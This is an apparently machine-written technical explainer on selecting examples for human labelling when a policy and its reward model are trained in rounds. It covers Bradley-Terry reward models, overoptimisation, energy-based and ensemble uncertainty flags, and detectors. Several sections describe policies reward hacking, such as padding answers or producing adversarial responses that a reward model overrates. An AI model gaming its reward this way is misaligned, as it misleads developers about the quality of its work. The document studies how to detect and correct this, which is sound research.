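# Choosing which examples to send for human labels when a policy and its reward model are trained in rounds

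## How a reward model goes out of date as the policy learns

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's judgements of its output, for goals that nobody knows how to write as a formula. It descends from preference-based reinforcement learning, which two research groups introduced independently in 2011 (Kaufmann, Weng et al., *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2023). For language models, it involves two networks. The policy is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should be higher for better responses. People compare a limited number of responses, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. The policy then trains against the reward model's scores, because annotators could not read everything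 the policy writes during training.

The reward model goes out of date because it is trained on responses from an early version of the policy, then used to score a policy that keeps changing. One remedy is to find the responses it is least able to score reliably, collect trustworthy labels for only those, retrain both models, and repeat.

### From comparisons to a policy

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two responses, with a label for the better one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of human judgements, with a prompt about who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred that answer. Annotators are asked for comparisons because people give consistent comparisons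 much more easily than consistent scores. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) reports this result for people judging short clips of video games and simulated robots.

To turn comparisons into scores, most RLHF work uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952. For a prompt x and responses A and B with rewards r(x, A) and r(x, B), the probability that a person prefers A is

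P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The reward model predicts a 50% chance that a labeler will prefer the first of two responses if their rewards are equal, 73% if the first response's reward is higher by 1, and 95% if it is higher by 3. The prediction depends only on this difference, so adding ten points to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction. A reward of 7 can only be interpreted by comparing it with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

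Training the reward model means choosing its parameters to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For each labelled pair the loss is

−log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)),

averaged over the dataset. A pair that the model ranks correctly with a lead of 3 adds about 0.05 to the sum, and a pair it ranks wrongly by the same margin adds about 3.05, so confident mistakes dominate. In practice developers take a pretrained language model, replace its output layer with one that produces a single number, and adjust the parameters by gradient descent.

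The policy then trains to maximise

average r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where y is a response that the policy π writes and π₀ is a reference policy, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of their probability under π divided by their probability under π₀. It is zero when the two policies agree, and β sets the price of moving away. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), samples responses, scores them and shifts the probabilities in small steps.

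Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses a property of this objective to train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. At the optimum, the reward equals β times the log-ratio of policy to reference, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so DPO replaces the reward in the Bradley-Terry loss with β times the log-ratio.

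### Where the scores go wrong

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) compares the best reward model a network can fit to unlimited labelled pairs from the first policy with the best it can fit to pairs from the current policy. On the current policy's responses, the old model can at most match the new one, and in general it does so only before the first update, so more labels from the first policy would not remove the difference. The argument assumes that no setting of the network reproduces human preferences exactly, so that greater accuracy on some responses means less on others. A network flexible enough to match human judgement everywhere would avoid this problem, given enough labels.

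The small size of real label sets makes the problem worse, because a neural network that learns from very limited feedback assigns wrong values to inputs it has not seen, as Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues argue in *RLHF Deciphered* (2024). The reward model scores some responses too high and others too low when they are unlike its training data, or out-of-distribution (OOD). Optimisation then leads the policy to write the overrated responses more often and the underrated ones less often, so the underrated responses, including whatever was good in them, fade from its output.

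Suppose the first policy's answers ran from 100 to 200 words, and the longer ones were usually better because they covered more of the question. When two answers differed by 50 words, annotators preferred the longer one 73% of the time. A reward model that gives 0.02 points per word fits this data, since 50 extra words add 1 point, and a 1-point lead corresponds to a 73% preference. Later, the policy produces a 400-word answer whose second half restates the first. The reward model scores it 4 points above the first half alone and predicts that people will prefer it 98% of the time. Nothing in the training data contradicts this prediction, because no answer there was longer than 200 words.

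The KL penalty does little to help. The best policy under the objective above multiplies each response's reference probability by e^(r/β). With β at 0.05, a value Ackermann and colleagues used, a 4-point lead in reward multiplies the padded answer's odds by e^80.

Something similar happens in actual training. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), ordinary RLHF doubled the average response length of Qwen3-8B, an open language model, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens on a chat benchmark. A variant that rescaled the reward to curb length gained as much or more on alignment benchmarks with responses averaging 1,178 tokens, which suggests that most of the extra text was padding. Reward models can also err in the other direction. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared concise and wordy correct answers to school mathematics questions and found that one reward model, DeBERTa, scored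 the wordy answers higher, while state-of-the-art models can overcorrect and score them lower. A developer who guards only against padding may therefore miss a reward model that penalises correct answers for being wordy.

### Overoptimisation

Overoptimisation occurs when the policy's score from the reward model keeps rising while its true quality falls. Measuring it takes a great many labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model instead of human annotators. This "gold" reward model had 6 billion parameters, and its scores were treated as the truth. The researchers used it to label 100,000 pairs, trained smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, and then optimised against those models.

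The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the curves fitted

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β are constants fitted to the curve (this β is unrelated to the KL price above). In the best-of-n case the peak comes at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain has gone. Larger reward models and more labels gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size predicted preferences hardly better than chance. A KL penalty worked like early stopping: it ended the journey sooner without improving the gold score at any given distance, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

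DPO is also prone to overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts in place of the gold score and found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO-type methods. Overoptimization persisted after correcting for length.

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how the amount of data affects the gain from optimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their law, the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and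 57.1% for M itself. A plain logarithm explained 99.0%, so it is clearer that the gain grows slowly than which formula it follows. The law also implies that the distance the policy can safely move grows like log M. Leaving aside a constant for how well labels carry over between prompts, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons lets the policy move only about twice as far.

At that rate, adding labels in bulk helps discouragingly little, which is a reason to ask whether better-chosen labels would help more. The theorem does not answer this because it assumes that someone chooses the pairs beforehand without any information about the rewards. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection to future work.

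### The loop

A method that chooses its labels as training proceeds repeats the following round.

1. Sample. The current policy writes two or more responses to each prompt in a batch. Such responses are on-policy.
2. Score. The reward model scores them, and a separate measure estimates how likely it is to be wrong about each, for instance from how unfamiliar the response is.
3. Flag. Examples whose measure passes a threshold receive a flag, a mark that the reward model may be misjudging them.
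4. Label. A selection rule picks pairs from the flagged examples until the label budget for the round runs out, and an oracle decides which response in each pair is better. The oracle is whatever costly source the developer treats as correct: a person, a domain expert, a strong AI judge or, in simulations, a gold reward model.
5. Update the reward model with the new pairs.
6. Update the policy, either against the new reward model or by DPO on the labelled pairs.
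7. Return to step 1 with the new policy.

In the padding example, the 400-word answers appear in step 1 of the second round, and any sensible measure of unfamiliarity flags them. The oracle prefers the concise version. This pair has a loss of 4.02, about thirteen times the 0.31 for an ordinary pair in which the reward model correctly scores the preferred answer 1 point higher, so training on it changes the parameters a lot.

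A test that flags unfamiliar responses can pick out some that the reward model already scores accurately, and labelling those spends money for little benefit. It can also miss errors in how the model scores familiar responses. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that mistakenly learned during training to give high scores to responses containing apologies. If apologies were common in the training data, a test for unfamiliarity could miss those responses.

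The idea of labeling the most informative examples comes from active learning, a branch of machine learning in which the learner's current state determines which examples go to an annotator. Liu and colleagues treat the RLHF version as a problem of experimental design, in which they must choose which comparisons to have labeled, and by whom, on a limited annotation budget. Christiano and colleagues had already built most of the loop in 2017, with three processes running in parallel. One trained the policy, one sent a person the pairs of clips on which several reward models disagreed most, and one refitted the reward models to all the answers so far. Requests were most frequent at the start, and their rate fell by about half each time the number of steps doubled. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. In *Outlier-Aware Preference Optimization for Large Language Models*,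 Srivastava, Nalli and colleagues (2025) used the loop to target out-of-distribution (OOD) examples, which they find with an energy-based score.

The method closest to the selective loop is iterated RLHF, which also collects new labels each round, but for every pair it samples. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds, each with new labels on 1,000 instructions. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but the gains tapered off after the third, and a little overoptimisation remained under every design tested. A gold reward model supplied the labels, so they cost almost nothing. The selective loop is for people who pay for each label, and it labels fewer pairs in the hope that most of those 1,000 labels repeat what the reward model has already learned.

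Collecting labels only once, at the start, costs even less but can fail badly. When Christiano and colleagues stopped collecting after the beginning of training, some agents playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and repeated the same rally endlessly. Ackermann and colleagues try to correct for this by reweighting the single collection, giving old pairs more weight when the current policy would be more likely to write them. On a summarisation task with a one-billion-parameter model, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% under PPO to 73.6%. Much of that gain may come from another change they made, which was to measure the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the first. In a separate single run, that change alone raised PPO from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. Reweighting also cannot supply a judgement on a kind of answer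 that the first policy almost never wrote.

A third family of methods makes the reward more cautious without collecting new labels. These include the KL penalty and giving each response the lowest score from several reward models, one of the options Wolf and colleagues tested. Both the cautious methods and the loop can respond to signs that the reward model is scoring responses unlike those it was trained on. The cautious methods mark such responses down or keep the policy away from them, but the reward model learns nothing from this, and an unusually good answer may be penalised along with a padded one. The loop sends responses to the oracle to find out which kind they are. The two approaches can be combined, and Wolf and colleagues kept a KL penalty in every round of relabelling.

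## Flagging unfamiliar examples with an energy score

A developer who wants labels only for the responses that a reward model misjudges has to find them before they are labeled. Srivastava and colleagues look for them with an energy-based score, a number computed from a network's outputs that tends to be low for inputs like the training data and high for unfamiliar ones. The idea comes from image recognition. A classifier trained only on animals and vehicles will still label a photograph of a house number as one or the other, and its confidence may be high.

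### Energy in image classifiers

A classifier computes one number per class, called a logit. It turns the logits f₁, …, f_K into probabilities by dividing each e^(f_k) by the sum of all of them. A low top probability would be the natural warning sign, but neural networks can produce top probabilities close to 1 on images far from anything in their training data. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed using the sum itself:

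E(x) = −log(e^(f₁) + … + e^(f_K)).

They flag an image when its energy exceeds a threshold, set so that a large share of familiar images (95% in their tests) fall below it. The score works with an already trained classifier and needs no tuning.

For an image of class y, training minimises −f_y plus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated logits. Each step raises the correct logit, f_y, in proportion to 1 − p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives the correct class, and lowers every other logit in proportion to its own probability. The largest logit contributes most to the sum, and on a familiar image it is usually the correct one, so the sum grows and the energy falls.

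This effect is harder to see in the classifier's confidence, because the logarithm of the top probability equals the energy plus the largest logit. Familiar images tend to have a low energy and a high largest logit, so the two partly cancel. Liu, Owens and colleagues compared a photograph from CIFAR-10, the dataset of small images they had trained the classifier on, with a picture of a house number. The confidence was 1.0 for the photograph and 0.99 for the house number, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

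When each threshold was set to accept 95% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, the one on confidence also accepted 51.0% of unfamiliar images, averaged over six sets, and the one on energy accepted 33.0%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, the figures were 80.4% and 73.6%, so even in its original setting the plain energy score could miss most of the unfamiliar images. The paper names active learning as another possible use of the score.

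### The same score on reward models

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, carried the formula over by treating the two responses in a pair as two classes and their rewards as the logits:

S = −log(e^(r₀) + e^(r₁)).

A high S means the pair is unfamiliar. This score was chosen because it needs only the rewards. Many other detectors need the network's internal representations or its training data, which the owners of reward models do not always release.

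Their test used one small reward model from the OpenAssistant project, built on the DeBERTa network, and a dataset of English summaries that people had compared. To create unfamiliar examples, they machine-translated the prompts, the summaries or both into French, German and Spanish. In the table below, accuracy is the share of pairs in which the preferred summary got the higher reward, and calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a random translated pair has a higher S than a random English one, so guessing gives 50%.

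| Prompt | Responses | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | – |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 63.1% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 72.8% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 77.1% |

Translated responses cost the reward model almost seven points of accuracy, and translated prompts only two. S was also better at detecting the responses.

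In a second experiment, LeVine and colleagues inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, with increasing probability. When the responses were mildly damaged, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. Under heavy damage, confidence dropped too, and calibration became better than on intact text. S detected heavy damage more easily than light damage, so it was least effective roughly where the reward model was most overconfident. The translations behaved like text in which each word had roughly a 15% chance of being altered. Random edits only crudely approximate what a policy would write, and the researchers do not claim that they represent any real shift. But a policy that changes in small steps will presumably produce mildly unfamiliar responses long before it produces very strange ones.

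The small effect of translated prompts may not carry over to prompts on new subjects, because translating an article doesn't change the kind of summary needed. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that prompts unfamiliar to the reward model often made RLHF of reasoning models unstable or caused it to collapse. Its developers responded by drawing prompts from the reward model's preference data and leaving out mathematics and competitive programming. They also found that larger reward models, such as one with 72 billion parameters, handled unfamiliar responses better, so the accuracy figures for DeBERTa are a poor guide to how much accuracy a large reward model would lose.

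Srivastava and colleagues use an energy-based score to pick the cases for the oracle in their version of the loop. They presented it at two workshops in 2025, with abstracts that differ only in the benchmark on which the policy improves. The Bi-Align workshop abstract reports improvement on LM Eval Harness, a collection of standard tests, most with fixed answers. The abstract for a workshop on uncertainty reports improvement on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations that a language model grades. Both report a better reward model on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model ranks pairs correctly.

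The abstracts contain no figures and omit the formula for the score, the threshold, the identity of the oracle and any comparison with labelling the same number of random pairs. LeVine and colleagues' S is the obvious candidate for the score, but the abstracts do not confirm it. They show that the full loop can improve both models, but not how much of the improvement came from the energy score and how much from the new labels.

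Work on reward models also uses "energy" in a second sense that is easy to confuse with this one. In *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, Lochab and Zhang (2025) train a small add-on network that rates how plausible a reward is for a given response, then adjust the reward step by step until its plausibility stops rising. This method outputs a corrected reward and doesn't send any pairs to an oracle. Before training the add-on, they discard the labelled pairs on which the original reward model disagrees with the human label, about a quarter of the total, although these are exactly the pairs a developer running the selective loop would be looking for.

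### What a flag is worth

For translated responses, LeVine and colleagues report a false positive rate of 71.5% at a true positive rate of 95% (FPR@95). They do not state which class counts as positive, but Liu, Owens and colleagues, whose score they use, count familiar examples as positive. If LeVine and colleagues do the same, a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar pairs also accepts 71.5% of pairs with translated responses and flags the other 28.5%.

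Suppose a round produces 10,000 pairs, of which 1,000 are shifted. The detector flags 735 pairs, 450 of the 9,000 familiar ones and 285 of the shifted ones. About 39% of the flagged pairs are shifted, compared with 10% of pairs drawn at random. If shifted examples were the positive class instead, the detector would catch 950 of them but also wrongly flag about 6,430 familiar pairs, and the oracle would have to label almost three quarters of the pool.

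The developer is paying to find pairs that the reward model ranks wrongly, but the model often ranks shifted pairs correctly, so a fourfold improvement over chance in finding shifted pairs yields few extra misjudged ones. In LeVine and colleagues' data, the reward model misjudged 27.7% of the familiar pairs and 34.3% of those with translated responses. Even a perfect detector of translation would raise the share of misjudged pairs among the purchased labels only from about 28% to 34%. With the real detector, and assuming that flagged pairs are misjudged at the average rate for their kind, the 735 flags would contain about 222 misjudged pairs, compared with about 208 in a random draw of the same size. Some of the misjudged pairs in either batch would be cases where annotators disagree, and more labels would not settle those.

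That assumption may be too harsh. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2024) tested detectors on image classifiers and found that every detector's failures were concentrated on familiar images the classifier had got wrong. If reward models behave similarly, many of the 450 false flags would be pairs the reward model had misjudged, which are worth labelling. The reward model may also learn more from a misjudged pair of an unfamiliar kind than from one of a kind it has seen thousands of times.

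How often a reward model misjudges unfamiliar responses also depends on where they come from. Translation changes a summary without regard to its reward, whereas training a policy selects for responses that score well, including those that score higher than they should. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) uses a language model's next-token probabilities to identify responses containing tokens that the preference data would not support at that point in the text. The share of such responses grew as the policy trained, and the reward model agreed with a gold reward model on only 58.1% of pairs made up of them.

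Reward models do even worse when a policy deliberately searches for their errors. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a policy to find poor responses that a chosen reward model would score highly. It succeeded more than 80% of the time against three leading reward models, one with 340 billion parameters. Some of these responses had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle. The three experiments measured errors in different ways, so their percentages are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that unfamiliarity predicts errors better on a trained policy's output than on translated summaries.

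It remains an imperfect guide even there, because a reward model can misjudge familiar responses, such as the apologies described earlier. *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling* (2026) makes the general point, about 11 scores of this family, that a score can detect unfamiliar inputs well and still be a harmful substitute for a measure of uncertainty. The paper also covers uncertainty in the detector itself, which depends on the finite sample used to fit it. A developer who sets the 5% threshold on 200 familiar pairs can easily end up with an actual false-flag rate between 2% and 8%, which would mean between 180 and 720 wasted labels in the pool above.

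### An offset that training leaves free

If one pair of responses has rewards 2 and 1, and another has rewards −3 and −4, the reward model predicts a 73% preference for the first response in both pairs. If the annotator agrees, each pair adds 0.31 to the training loss. But S is −2.3 for the first pair and 2.7 for the second, so with a threshold of zero, only the second pair goes to the oracle.

This happens because Bradley-Terry rewards have a free offset. Adding C(x) to every reward for a prompt x doesn't change any prediction, but it lowers S by C(x). S needs an absolute measurement, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a reward model is only a proxy trained from comparisons.

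Writing m for the average of the two rewards and d for their difference makes the problem easier to see:

S = −m − log(e^(d/2) + e^(−d/2)).

The labels train the reward model on d. A training step on a pair pushes the preferred response's reward up and the other's down by equal amounts, which would leave m unchanged if the rewards were independent. In practice m drifts because all the rewards come from one set of parameters, but nothing in the loss moves it towards a value that reflects familiarity. Training does control d, but d has little effect on S. Raising d from 0 to 3 lowers S by only 0.86, and many human preferences are too uncertain to justify a difference of 3.

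Image classifiers have the same freedom, since adding 5 to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Two classifiers with the same predictions and losses can therefore have completely different energies. Liu, Owens and colleagues describe the energy as theoretically aligned with the density of the training data, but this alignment is a regularity that happened to hold on their images. It may well be weaker in reward models, because a classifier can become almost certain of the right class, which drives the correct logit up and the energy down, while a reward model trained on the labels of annotators who disagree learns only modest differences in reward.

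Each way of dealing with the offset has a drawback. Comparing S only among pairs for the same prompt cancels C(x), but the score then cannot show that a prompt is unfamiliar. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) fixes the offset during training by adding a small penalty on the squared sum of each pair's rewards, which it introduces so that several reward models can be compared. The penalty pulls m towards zero on the training pairs. Where it succeeds, S depends only on d and ranks pairs exactly as the reward model's confidence does, so the energy score adds nothing on familiar data.

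In a variant for classifiers, Liu, Owens and colleagues fine-tune the network on a collection of outliers, with a loss that pushes the energy of familiar images below one margin and that of outliers above another. On CIFAR-10, this cut the share of unfamiliar images mistaken for familiar ones from 33.0% to 3.3%. Adapting this to a reward model would require examples of unfamiliar responses in advance, but the responses that matter are ones a future policy has not yet written.

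In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) consider uncertainty ill-defined for any reward model that is trained on comparisons but scores each response separately. They train a model that reads both responses together and outputs only the difference in reward, so there is no offset, and they add a distance-aware measure of uncertainty.

### High rewards look familiar

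The second problem, which remains after the offset is fixed, is that sorting pairs by energy is close to sorting them by the reward of their better response, lowest first. The quantity log(e^(r₀) + e^(r₁)) is at least the higher of the two rewards and exceeds it by at most 0.69, so S is almost exactly the higher reward with its sign reversed.

At 0.02 points per word, the padded 400-word answer gets a reward of 8 and its 200-word first half gets 4, so the pair has an S of −8.0. An ordinary pair from the first policy, with answers of 150 and 200 words, has an S of −4.3, and a pair of 100-word answers has an S of −2.7. A developer who flags the highest energies would therefore send the short answers to the oracle, and the padded pair would rank as the most familiar in the batch. A detector that measured length, or distance from the training responses, would have ranked the padded pair as the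 least familiar.

Policy training makes this worse. The policy learns to write responses with higher rewards, which mean lower energy. A threshold fixed in the first round therefore flags fewer pairs as training goes on, whether the policy is improving or exploiting the reward model. Resetting the threshold each round restores the number of flags but still puts the pairs with the lowest rewards first. The adversarial responses that Bukharin and colleagues found would also go unflagged, because their search kept only responses that the target reward model scored highly.

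The energy score did better than chance on translated summaries, with an AUROC of 72.8%, and a developer who can see only the reward model's outputs has few alternatives. But because S closely follows the higher reward, the result mostly means that this reward model tended to give translated summaries lower rewards. The score is therefore useful for finding responses that the reward model underrates, such as a good answer in an unusual form, whereas overoptimisation comes from responses that the model overrates. Flagging unusually low energies as well would catch some of those, along with many excellent answers that deserve their scores, but the developer would then just be auditing the highest and lowest rewards.

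### Detectors that do not rely on the reward

Later detectors for image classifiers perform much better than the plain energy score. LeVine and colleagues (2024) replaced the fixed formula with one that divides the logits by a temperature the network learns to set for each input. With ImageNet as the familiar data, the plain score let through 71.0% of unfamiliar images and theirs let through 40.0%. Combining their score with a method that reshapes the network's internal activations reduced this to 3.7%. These gains require changing the network before training or having access to its internals. An improved energy score on a reward model would also still have to account for the direction of the reward.

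A more direct approach looks at the reward model's internal representation of a response and ignores the reward. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to keep only the information that helps predict preferences. They then record where the responses of the starting policy lie in its internal space, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and measure how far a new response h lies from them:

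D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ).

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to departures in directions where the starting policy's responses vary little. If those responses follow a normal distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution, so the researchers can flag any response so distant that fewer than 1% of the starting policy's responses would be as far away. Across four language models and 15 datasets, responses that GPT-4 had identified as exploiting the reward model were far from the starting policy's responses, while the trained policy's ordinary responses stayed close to them. The exploiting responses had high rewards, so S would have tended not to flag them. Miao and colleagues use the distance to penalise the policy and to decide when to stop training. A developer could as easily use it to choose which responses to label, if they can train the reward model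 this way and access its internals.

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) also uses the reward model's internal activations. It analyses them with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses another network's activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. It finds that reward models rely on unstable features when their preferences are unstable, and that this pattern is distinct enough to detect without retraining. This comes closer to detecting misjudgement than a test of unfamiliarity does, because a familiar response can also activate an unstable feature. The paper leaves monitoring during RLHF to future work.

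When a model's internals are inaccessible, a developer can have a language model read the responses instead. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines material from eleven public datasets to test how well off-the-shelf language models recognise reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in how its work is scored. Their AUROC on the main open-ended task ranged from 81.7% to 96.2%. The four strongest models were less accurate on two of the datasets, and *RH-Detect* identifies long exchanges with tool use as the area most in need of work. These figures are not comparable with the 72.8% for translated summaries, because the task is different and a language model costs far more to run than a two-reward formula. If the oracle is itself a strong AI judge, having a language model read every response to choose which ones to send could use up much of the saving.

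All of these detectors flag unfamiliar examples, which are not always the ones the reward model misjudges, so the most useful test for a labelling loop is how many of the reward model's errors a flag finds. *RewardUQ* (2026) comes closer to this test for reward models that attach an interval to each score. It counts a prediction as confident when the intervals for the two responses do not overlap, then checks whether confident predictions are correct. A detector could do well on that check even if it is bad at recognising French.

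## Flagging with ensembles and distance-aware models

A good flag responds only to epistemic uncertainty in the reward model's predictions. This uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more labels reduce it. They don't remove aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from real disagreement or noise in the labels. Ensembles estimate epistemic uncertainty by training several reward models and comparing their predictions, while distance-aware models measure how far a new pair lies from the training pairs.

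### Telling the two kinds of uncertainty apart

*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) includes pairs of sampled answers that illustrate both kinds. One pair answers a question about the main reason for a 1933 American order against hoarding gold. Both answers give the same reason in nearly the same words, except that one has "main rationale" where the other has "main reason". An annotator who must pick one will choose more or less at random, and a thousand more labels would not change that. Another pair answers a question about whether a remark on the water in vegetables is positive or negative in sentiment, and the two answers are "positive" and "Neutral." Annotators may well have a clear preference here, but a reward model trained on few such questions cannot predict which answer they prefer.

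A single reward model could predict 50% for both pairs, so its prediction does not separate them. Several plausible reward models can. If model k predicts that a person will prefer the first response with probability p_k, and p̄ is the average of these predictions, the variance of the label splits in two:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of (p_k − p̄)² + average of p_k(1 − p_k).

The term with p_k − p̄ measures how much the models disagree, and is the epistemic part. The other term measures how random each model expects the annotator's choice to be, and is the aleatoric part. If three models all predict 50% for the gold pair, the total is 0.25 and all of it is aleatoric. If they predict 88%, 50% and 12% for the sentiment pair, the total is again 0.25, but about 0.10 of it is epistemic.

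Some reward models output a variance along with each reward, but this variance is not a usable flag. *RewardUQ* explains that these models learn it as noise in the reward itself, which makes it aleatoric. A developer who flagged by it would tend to send the oracle the pairs on which annotators disagree most. Flagging pairs whose two rewards are close has a similar defect, because it selects the gold pair as readily as the sentiment pair.

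### Several heads on one backbone

The members of an ensemble learn from the same labels but start from different random parameters, so their predictions tend to be similar where labels are plentiful and can differ where labels are scarce. Christiano and colleagues could train whole networks separately in their work on video games. Training and scoring with five separate language models would take about five times as much compute as with one. A design that needs less compute shares one backbone, the large pretrained network that turns a prompt and a response into a list of numbers called an embedding. Each member is then only a small head that turns the embedding into a reward.

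Asghari and colleagues add 100 heads to a nine-billion-parameter backbone, which increases its size by less than 5%. Each head sums the outputs of two small networks, one trained and one fixed at its random starting values. The fixed network makes each head's initial predictions different, and training corrects them only where the labels provide relevant information, so the predictions still differ elsewhere. For each prompt, the researchers sample 16 responses, compute the variance of the 100 predicted preferences for every possible pair, and send the highest-variance pair for labeling.

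Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is another way to get members that differ. It trains a separate small set of extra parameters in every layer for each member. Monte Carlo dropout needs only one model. It switches off a random part of the network on each pass and treats the outputs of repeated passes as if they came from separate members.

The number of ensemble members limits how precisely a developer can measure the spread. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, put the relative error of a variance estimated from K members at √(2/(K − 1)), which is 71% for five members and would be 14% for 100. This error especially affects flagging, which selects the largest estimates. Suppose 10,000 pairs all have the same true variance, and the members' scores follow a normal distribution. With five members, about 250 pairs will by chance have an estimated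 variance more than 2.8 times the true one, and a rule that flags the largest spreads would send those pairs to the oracle. With 100 members, the 250 largest estimates would start at only 1.3 times the true variance.

### Comparing score differences

Suppose three heads score the gold pair and the sentiment pair like this:

| Pair | Head | First response | Second response | Difference | Predicted preference for the first |
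|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| Gold | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 50% |
| Gold | 3 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| Sentiment | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| Sentiment | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| Sentiment | 3 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 12% |

The scores of each gold answer have a standard deviation of 3, and those of each sentiment answer have a standard deviation of 1. A developer who flags pairs by the spread of single scores would therefore send the gold pair to the oracle first, even though the heads agree completely about it. Their scores for it differ only by a constant that each head adds to every response to that prompt, which Bradley-Terry training does not determine. The difference between the two answers' scores has a standard deviation of 0 for the gold pair and 2 for the sentiment pair, so flagging by that spread correctly sends the sentiment pair first.

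The reason is visible in the formula for the variance of a difference:

Var(r_A − r_B) = Var(r_A) + Var(r_B) − 2 Cov(r_A, r_B).

Offsets that vary from head to head raise both variances and the covariance by the same amount, so they cancel in the variance of the score difference. That variance is 9 + 9 − 18 = 0 for the gold pair. For the sentiment pair, where a head that scores one answer higher scores the other lower, it is 1 + 1 + 2 = 4.

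Published methods do not always take the difference between two responses' rewards before measuring how much the heads disagree. *RewardUQ* puts an interval around each response's reward, which for small heads extends two standard deviations either side of the average. Three heads that all put one response 2 points ahead would still count as unconfident if they added offsets of 0, 3 and −3 to both rewards, because the two 12-point-wide intervals would overlap. To prevent this, the framework can add the penalty from *Helping or Herding?*, a step *RewardUQ* describes as crucial and often overlooked, but a flag based on differences works without it.

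A developer still has to choose between the spread of the score differences and the spread of the predicted preferences, which Asghari and colleagues use. The two can rank pairs in opposite orders. For example, three heads might have learned to give 0.018, 0.020 and 0.022 points per word. On an ordinary pair whose answers differ by 50 words, the score differences are 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and the predicted preferences for the longer answer run from 71% to 75%. The padded answer described earlier is 200 words longer than its rival, so the score differences are 3.6, 4.0 and 4.4, and the predictions run from 97% to 99%. The score differences spread four times as widely on the padded pair, but the predictions spread less than half as widely because the logistic curve flattens out near certainty. The score differences are therefore probably the better choice for finding overrated responses.

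### When all the heads are wrong together

In the padding example, even the least confident head assigns 97% probability to the wrong answer. No measure of disagreement helps much if all the members have learned the same mistake.

For each task and model size, *Helping or Herding?* built 25 reward models by pretraining a network five times and fine-tuning each result five times, changing only the random seeds. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out data. Once a policy had trained against one of them, they disagreed more about its responses, which is what an ensemble needs to flag those responses. But models from the same pretraining run disagreed less than models from different runs, and they tended to overrate the same outputs. Gleave and Irving had already suspected in 2022 that shared pretraining caused their own negative results with ensembles.

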